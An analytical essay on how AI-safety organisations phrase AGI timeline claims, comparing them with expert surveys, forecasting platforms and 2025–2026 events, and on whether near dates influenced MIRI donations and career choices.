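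If readers treat "plausible" like "possibly" in Wark's survey, about half of them will think of 40% to 60%, and most of the rest will think of a figure between 10% and 80%. A reader who takes it to mean "you can't rule it out" might think of 5%. Readers may also assign a higher probability because the stakes are so great. According to *Lost in Translation*, a paper on how people understand the IPCC's terms, people read the same expression as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad.

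The second vague term is "AGI". Two readers who both hear "50%" may have different milestones in mind, as Todd's own estimate showed. Readers may also assign a higher probability to an event when it is vaguely defined. Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres, though they note that other differences between the sentences could explain this.

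"By 2030" is also ambiguous, because it can mean before the year begins or before it ends. In December 2026, those deadlines are about three and four years away. "The next few years" is even more ambiguous. In Wark's survey, 34% of respondents took it to mean two to five years, 30% two to four and 19% two to three. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI called the next few years a possible window of opportunity, so some donors would have expected the window to close in 2028 and others in 2030.

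Suppose the writer of the "plausible" sentence means 20% and a reader takes it to mean 50%. The writer has good reasons for choosing "plausible" over "unlikely". "Unlikely" would be accurate, but it would draw readers' attention to AGI not arriving, and a 20% chance of something so important deserves preparation. Kent described the same problem for an important event with a 30% chance. He warned that "improbable" would sound more negative than the writer intended, and that avoiding this would take a few more words.

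The reader also has good reasons for taking the sentence to mean about 50%. They can't see the forecast behind it, and 50% was the most common answer for the closest words in Wark's survey. They may also think that an organisation wouldn't mention 2030, or reorganise its work around that date, unless it thought AGI had a good chance of arriving by then. In the sea-level study, the same people made both judgements, so the gap between 20% and 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the writer was dishonest or the reader careless.

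The probability a reader infers from these words could change what they do. Suppose work done now is worth three times as much if AGI arrives by 2030 as it is if AGI arrives later. Arrival by 2030 then accounts for 43% of the work's expected value if the reader infers a 20% probability, and 75% if they infer 50%. The first figure supports planning for both early and late arrival, while the second might persuade a student to give up a degree.

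The writer could remove most of the ambiguity by adding a probability, a definition and a source. With invented figures, the sentence might read:

> We think there is about a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, AI will be able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This is the median answer from 30 of our staff, surveyed in February 2025. Their answers ranged from 5% to 60%.

The new version keeps the word "chance", which draws readers' attention to the possibility that AGI arrives. The number should do the same, since most readers in one of the climate experiments focused on the event happening when the forecast gave only a range, 10–33%. Some readers will still misread it, as 18% of best guesses in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues fell outside the stated range even with numbers in brackets.

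### Is a vague word more honest when there is no firm number?

Many forecasters would object that they don't have an exact figure in mind. They might say 15% on Monday and 35% on Thursday, so a vague word would describe their belief accurately, while printing 20% would suggest a calculation nobody has made. Budescu reports that most people avoid exact probabilities for this reason, and prefer words because they seem more natural.

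Kent accepted a version of this defence. He wanted to reserve "possible", without an adjective such as "serious", for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He meant the word to prompt readers to make contingency plans. Someone who has no idea whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 1% or 90% could reasonably write only that it is possible.

Few organisations that appeal to a date are in that position. 80,000 Hours would hardly have reorganised around AGI if it thought the chance of AGI by 2030 might well be 1%, so it must have had a rough minimum in mind. Writers can publish a minimum, as Karnofsky did with his 10% in 2016, or a range they call unstable, as Muehlhauser did. Both acknowledged their uncertainty and still gave numbers that readers could dispute.

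Some readers will also turn a vague word into a number, and their numbers may differ more than the forecaster's own guesses do from day to day. Budescu and colleagues suspected that readers of IPCC reports disagreed more about what the reports' probability terms meant than the scientists did about the climate.

The defence is weakest when a group is speaking. Kent was disturbed by the planner's misunderstanding, but more so when he learned that members of his own board had approved "serious possibility" while privately putting the odds anywhere from 20% to 80%. If the staff of 80,000 Hours disagreed about the date of AGI as much as they had about the risk of catastrophe, they could all have approved "plausible" without noticing the disagreement.

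Teigen thinks researchers are wrong to treat words like "plausible" as poor substitutes for numbers, because people also use them to express attitudes and recommendations. An organisation that calls a date "plausible" is also telling readers to take it seriously, which it wouldn't do by writing only "20%". But it could give the number and state its recommendation separately, for example by writing that it considers 20% high enough to justify changing careers. Readers can then accept the forecast and reject the advice, or the other way round.

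Vague words also let speakers express uncertainty while saving face, as Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. If 2030 passes without AGI, readers won't be able to show that "plausible" was wrong, but they could score a 20% forecast together with the organisation's other forecasts.

According to Wintle and colleagues, a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first because they feared that readers would mistake the figures for scientific calculations. They came to accept the practice, and the head of the trial reported that the numbers made people pay closer attention to the judgements behind them.

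## How the claims compare with expert surveys, forecasting platforms and events

Readers can also compare a phrase such as "plausible by 2030" with forecasts made outside the organisation at the time. Researchers had begun surveying AI experts about when AGI would arrive before MIRI's 2015 drive, and forecasting sites and panels have since published their own estimates.

### Outside forecasts from 2012 to 2026

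Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, when only a small minority of researchers were trying to build general AI directly. The response rate was 65% among people at those conferences and 10% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that experts with no special interest in AGI would be more cautious, and put the same question to other AI and robotics researchers. The median date was 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

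*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its stricter sense, which covers every task. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz calls this a very high bar because it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that put the date at 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every task. Grace's 2022 survey also arrived at 2060.

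*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* then put the date at 2047, based on the 2023 survey. Researchers' expectations had shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, and shifted by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The forecasting site Metaculus has moved further. It asks separately about a weak and a strong form of AGI, and on 31 October 2022 its users' median forecasts were 2028 and 2040. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists these beside the answers from a tournament of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050. Three months after those Metaculus forecasts, Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI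 by 2030. By 2025, the Metaculus median was 2031.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when its long-running panel expected AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters gave it only an 80% chance of happening this century, so their overall chance of arrival by 2047 is about 40% and reaches 50% later.

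| Forecast | Who answered | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people (31% of those asked) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 researchers (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 |
| The same survey | A subset | Every job, better and more cheaply | 2036 | 2138 |
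| 2022 survey | 738 researchers (17%) | Every task | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 survey | 2,778 researchers (15%) | Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| The same survey | A subset | Every job | 2037 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Users of the site | AGI | Not given | 2039 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Users of the site | AGI | Not given | 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters on its panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | Not given | After 2047 |

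### Why the forecasts disagree

Some of the differences arise because the surveys asked about different milestones. A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person should arrive before one that does everything better and more cheaply. But Walsh used the easier milestone and still got 2061, the same year Grace and colleagues got with the harder one. So the gap between his answer and Müller and Bostrom's probably has more to do with whom they surveyed than with the milestone.

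The largest gap is the one Yudkowsky noticed in the 2016 survey, between people asked about every task and people asked about every job. It was still 69 years in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors* does not explain it. Before answering, the people asked about jobs had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Having just thought about the jobs hardest to automate, they probably gave later dates. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that no major disruption would slow science down.

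The answers also depend on whether the survey supplies the years or the probabilities. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, 2040 and 2057, so an organisation could get an earlier or later date by choosing one of the two question formats.

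Müller and Bostrom used only the first method. The 2016 median by that method was 2057. AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace's surveys, noted that this was later than in any comparable earlier survey that it knew of.

To turn the answers into one curve, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The average also hides a lot of disagreement. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74.

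Between 79% and 85% of the people Grace's team contacted didn't reply, so the respondents may not be representative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. To reduce this problem, Grace's team didn't mention the subject in its invitations, and in 2016 it found that people who hadn't replied were similar to respondents in seniority, citations and country. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This eases the concern about enthusiasts, but it also means most answers came from people who had given the question little thought.

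### How to match a claim to a survey

A claim can be compared with a survey only if both concern roughly the same event and year, and the claim implies at least a rough probability. MIRI's April 2017 estimate is a good one to compare with surveys because it gave a year, and its wording suggests a 20% to 50% chance of AGI by 2035.

The nearest survey is the one from 2016, which gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years (2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (2061). On a straight line between those points, the chance by 2035 is

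10% + 40% × (2035 − 2025) / (2061 − 2025) ≈ 21%.

HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI, so the same researchers would presumably have given AGI by 2035 a somewhat higher chance. That estimate would fall towards the lower end of MIRI's range, so MIRI's wording matches the survey.

Using a different survey question could change this conclusion. By the same method, Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole gave their version of HLMI a 39% chance by 2035, and the most-cited scientists among them gave it 27%, both also within MIRI's range. But people who answered the jobs question in 2016 gave the automation of every job just under 10% by 2035, which would make MIRI look alarmist. The task question is the better match here, because AGI is about what AI can do, and respondents to the jobs question had first been asked about a series of occupations.

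The table below applies this method to nine claims. "Ahead" means the claim made AGI sound nearer or more certain than the outside forecast did, and "behind" means the opposite. All figures between survey points are straight-line estimates, so they could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

| Claim | Outside forecast from about the same time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2015: smarter-than-human AI "may be 50+ years away" | Müller and Bostrom: only about a 20% chance that HLMI takes that long | Behind |
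| MIRI, April 2017: "medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035 | 2016 survey: 21% for HLMI by 2035 | Matching |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017: "perhaps around 10%" for human-level AI in 10 to 20 years | 2016 survey: 12% by 2027, 23% by 2037 | Slightly behind |
| OpenAI, July 2023: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | 2023 survey: about 16% for HLMI by 2030, and much less for superintelligence | Ahead |
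| MIRI, January 2024: AGI "soon", with a staff median of about 2032 | 2023 survey: 2047; Metaculus: 2039 | Ahead |
| 80,000 Hours, March 2025: AGI by 2030 is "plausible" | Metaculus: median of 2031 | Matching |
| Anthropic's website, on its March 2025 recommendations: powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Metaculus: median of 2031 | Ahead |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 strategy: AI that does the most valuable cognitive tasks will likely exist by 2040 | Forecasting Research Institute: below 40% by 2040, for a harder milestone | Probably ahead |
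| Google DeepMind hiring post, July 2026: AGI "might come soon" | None, because the post gives no year | Not comparable |

No survey in the table included a question about when superintelligence would arrive, so the verdict on OpenAI rests on combining two other answers. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI about a 12% chance by 2028, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession two years after HLMI. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2030. The respondents' own figure may be higher, since people who expect HLMI early probably also expect fast progress afterwards. "Could" is compatible with even a 1% chance, but a researcher deciding whether to change fields is unlikely to have thought it meant a chance that small.

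The AGI timeline 80,000 Hours gave in 2025 differed greatly from the superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030. Metaculus is the fairer comparison, because the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT, more than two years earlier. But Metaculus users choose to take part and are probably more interested in AI than most forecasters. A close match with Metaculus shows that 80,000 Hours wasn't making up its date, but not that forecasters in general agreed with it.

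In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours called 2040 a conservative date. It is conservative by the standards of people in AI safety, but the institute's panel would not agree. Some of the difference comes from using different milestones, because AI could do most of the valuable cognitive work in an economy long before it outperformed excellent professionals in every desk job. The panel also answered in the spring, before several of the year's biggest advances.

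### Eighteen months of forecasts against events

A claim that AGI would arrive sooner than the surveys predicted could still be right, because the surveys may have underestimated the pace of progress. In October 2026, Todd checked a range of forecasts against what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it, as had Todd himself.

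Todd had joined the institute's panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. His predictions for both tests were higher than those of most of the panel.

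Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be bringing in a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everybody expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem.

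Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though only slightly. By Todd's estimate, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The effect on an AGI date depends on whether the delay stays fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic's forecast of "early 2027" was about two years away. If events always come up to a year later than leaders say, that becomes early 2028 at the latest. If they take up to three times as long as leaders say, it becomes early 2031 at the latest. Todd's 18 months of evidence can't distinguish well between these two patterns.

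Several of Todd's misses also came from a single mistake. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which made several of those forecasts too slow. If it had faded, the same cautious forecasts might now look sensible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to models trained to reason.

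Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath clearly exceeds what people expected in 2026, but an AGI would also have to do most other intellectual work.

The surveys' AGI dates have hardly been tested. In 2016, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but that is only weak evidence about their 50% date of 2061. They also expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was already doing so in 2022. That error is a reason to suspect that 2061 is too late, but writing essays is a small part of what HLMI would have to do.

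### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario with a near date, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers who took the year in the title as a median therefore overestimated the writers' confidence.

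*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks how individual forecasters changed their minds. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Of the people it follows, only Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. According to the post, forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next. The pattern suggests that they may also influence each other.

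The scenario has held up well so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which would put them two to five months behind it 18 months after publication. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In the summer of 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, still saw little reason to change their timelines much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described them as slightly shorter. Less than three months later, the forecasters changed their minds, mainly because of the METR report that Jurkovic also relied on.

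### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

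METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely fitted to the tests than its competitors' are. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, the kind AI learns most easily.

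Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

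Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives the same answer (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). By this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

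They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest arrival, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

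This is a big change to base mainly on one report. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, in which case the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.24, which is much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues did check the result in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research ability gave the end of 2027 at the latest, and extending Anthropic staff's own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but most rely on data from the same company over the same year.

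### Kokotajlo and Erdil agree about the present

Ege Erdil, whom Ord chose to represent long timelines, discussed this with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast at the end of November. In his summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says that he expected a debate but that they agreed on much more than he had thought they would. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040.

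They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers will probably make AI much better with the computers they already have, and that each improvement will help them find the next. Present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear quickly. Erdil accepts that this might happen but doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that these improvements would continue for long.

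Test scores can't settle this disagreement, because both men accept them. Someone could have predicted every result on FrontierMath and still not know whether automated research will run short of computing power. Kokotajlo's record on *AI 2027* is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do next summer, but a weaker reason to trust him about automated research, which nobody has yet observed from beginning to end.

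The next two years will provide some evidence about which forecaster to trust, though less than people may expect. Suppose a donor trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally now, and takes Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" to mean 55%, compared with Erdil's 20%. If the intelligence explosion hasn't happened by the start of 2029, the donor should trust Erdil somewhat more, by 80 to 45, or about 64% to 36%. If it has, the donor should favour Kokotajlo by 55 to 20, or about 73% to 27%.

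For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, as well as robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

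## Whether talk of near AGI changed donations and careers

Whether an appeal's AGI timeline is accurate is a separate question from whether it attracts donors or applicants. To measure the timeline's effect, researchers would ideally send similar people the same appeal with different AGI dates and count who gives or applies. The next best evidence would be a change in donations or applications after an organisation changed its wording, while other influences stayed the same. That has rarely happened since 2015, because AI kept improving and the organisations changed too.

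### An experiment that varied the date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment that was close to the ideal test, but it asked about jobs, not donations. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three groups given a date were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the fourth group, but they didn't want different policies.

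Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found that date more credible than 2026. If so, an organisation that uses a near date to get attention may lose some readers. But the result doesn't show that 2060 raised worry more than 2026 did, because the two effects could be almost the same size and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

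The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups 80% of the time. It would often have missed a smaller difference, which can still benefit an appeal that reaches half a million people.

Another possible explanation is that many Americans already expected AGI very soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median guess was two years, excluding respondents who thought AGI would never come. Someone who expects AGI in 2025 has no reason to be alarmed by a forecast of 2026, and might find a forecast of 2030 reassuring. But the public's answers vary widely between surveys, and most respondents have probably never had to act on their guess.

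### Concern, stated intentions and action

Several other studies tested messages about AI risk without varying the predicted date of AGI. According to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms.

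A live event seems to have had a similar effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares himself gave about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

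Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the case for one for an hour. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% of those 89 agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. In Noah Wilson's pilot test of outreach material, 79% of participants reported more concern after about three minutes. This is even weaker evidence, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess the expected answer when asked whether it worried them.

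An organisation that convinces people AI is dangerous may still not get them to act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may have left AI out because they thought that nothing could be done, or that extinction was a long way off.

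Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would make people act. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Because this method ranks messages against each other, one theme has to come last even if all of them work. It also doesn't show whether the top message would get anyone to sign a petition. The researchers are campaigners themselves, and they argue for talking to the public about everyday harms.

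Trippenbach and colleagues' result is probably more useful for winning support for a law than for recruiting forty good applicants. A fellowship can have more applicants than places even if 99.9% of the public isn't interested. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the group most likely to apply, existential risk came fourth out of six. The researchers also suspect that people already in AI safety are unusually able to think about their own deaths and keep working.

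The best evidence on whether changing people's opinions leads them to act comes from other causes, such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and try to get them to sign a real petition. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

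The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Even so, it raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best method. The methods differed so little that a modest link between changing minds and getting signatures would have been hard to see.

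Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, and changed behaviour mainly among people who did. If the same pattern holds for AI safety, a near date for AGI may convince doubters that the subject matters without leading them to donate, while people who have worried about AI for years may need only a deadline and a short form. But signing a petition takes a minute, and people may leave a degree for different reasons.

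### MIRI's drives from 2015 to 2019

MIRI's fundraising is the longest series available for comparing wording with money.

| Drive | Raised | Donors | Wording about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | "Sometime this century", in one version |
| Winter 2015 | About $330,000 | — | "May be 50+ years away" |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,316 | 247 | "15 years away, or 150 years" |
| December 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | "Over the next few decades", in a conditional sentence |
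| Winter 2018 | $946,981 | 345 | No date |
| Winter 2019 | — (goal of $1 million) | — | "Down the road" |
| December 2025 | $3,402,437, including $1.6 million in matching | About 350 | The next few years "may be" an important window |

The donor counts are approximate because MIRI's pages differ slightly. For example, MIRI (2018) gives 341 donors for the 2017 drive rather than 358.

The biggest change in this period was a 62% fall in the total raised by MIRI's fundraiser between 2017 and 2018, although the wording of the appeals hardly changed and both included little about when AGI would arrive. MIRI noted that Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 near the end of the 2017 drive, which equals about half of the fall. A year later, when cryptocurrency prices were much lower, holders of cryptocurrency provided only about 6% of the drive, according to MIRI's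 *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

Nobody could detect the effect of a phrase that made donors 20% more generous against swings of that size. The comparison between 2015 and 2016 has the same problem on a smaller scale. MIRI went from describing AGI's arrival as "sometime this century" to mentioning 15 years, and raised 7% less than in the previous summer. But it had also replaced its two yearly drives with a single one in the autumn. In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), Soares guessed that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. He was probably right, because donors closed the gap in December.

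Fundraising deadlines had a much more visible effect on donations. In 2016, donors nearly doubled the total in the final week. MIRI had raised $543,373 by the last morning of its summer 2015 drive (MIRI, 2015), so about $89,000, or 14% of the final sum, arrived that day or shortly afterwards.

### The December 2025 drive

About as many people gave to MIRI in 2025 as in 2017 and 2018, even though forecasts of AGI had moved decades nearer and MIRI had a bestselling book. This may mean that a near date isn't enough to bring in more donors. But MIRI could also easily have lost most of its old supporters, because it hadn't held a drive for six years and had replaced its research programme with a campaign. About 155 of the 2025 donors had given before and 195 were new. Shorter timelines may have brought in the new donors, but so could the book, which gives no date for AGI.

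The average donor gave more in 2025 than in 2018. Matching funds made up about 37% of the 2018 total, so donors themselves gave roughly $600,000. In 2025 they gave $1,802,437, about three times as much, though the actual increase is a little smaller because the 2025 figure includes money from donors' employers and the 2018 figure doesn't. Cryptocurrency can't easily explain the rise, since prices fell for much of autumn 2025. Shorter timelines might explain it, but so might the book, inflation, seven years of pay rises in the technology industry, or a very large matching offer. About 50 people gave around $5,000 or more, so a few large gifts could account for much of the difference.

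The dates of the gifts show that the deadline strongly influenced when people gave. MIRI received $514,853 in direct gifts before 25 December and $1,287,584 (71%) in the last week of the month, including $582,427 (32%) on 31 December. If donors had spread their gifts evenly over the month, 23% would have come in the last week and 3% on the last day.

The matching offer and the American tax year both ended that day. According to the final count, donors had given $1,220,010 before then, so about $380,000 of the matching money was still unclaimed that morning.

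This explains when people gave, but not why. Somebody who decided in October to support MIRI because they expected AGI by 2030 might still have waited until New Year's Eve to pay. The late rush is therefore not evidence against an effect of timelines either.

In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the drive's goal, in response to the shortfall, according to MIRI. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is behind Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. Together they gave more than seven times what the 350 donors had. MIRI's announcement doesn't explain why Moskovitz gave. If he did so because he thought AGI was close, the prospect of near AGI brought MIRI more money in 2026 than every drive in the table combined. Otherwise, it may have brought in very little.

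### Large funders and new wealth

Some large funders say that AGI timelines influence them, as Karnofsky did when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. In 2025, Open Philanthropy began *A Call for AI Safety Research* by telling researchers that many people in the field now expected human-level AI "within a decade", and that the possibility was worth planning for. These statements are better evidence of an effect than anything in MIRI's totals, because the people who decided on the money gave their reasons. But these funders had investigated the question themselves, so their statements don't show that an appeal with a date in it would persuade a reader who hasn't.

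In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in grants for AI safety, and expected the annual total to pass $1 billion soon. If a dozen of them changed their minds about timelines, it would affect funding more than any fundraising page.

The success of AI companies has since become another source of money. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. At that valuation, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient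 Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI lists its shares too. Both figures cover all charity, and AI safety will get only part of the money.

This wealth makes the effect of appeals even harder to isolate. Rapid progress in AI makes AGI seem nearer and also raises the value of shares in AI companies. Many people who hold those shares were worried about AI long before they were rich, so donations to AI safety would rise as timelines shortened even if none of these donors had read an appeal.

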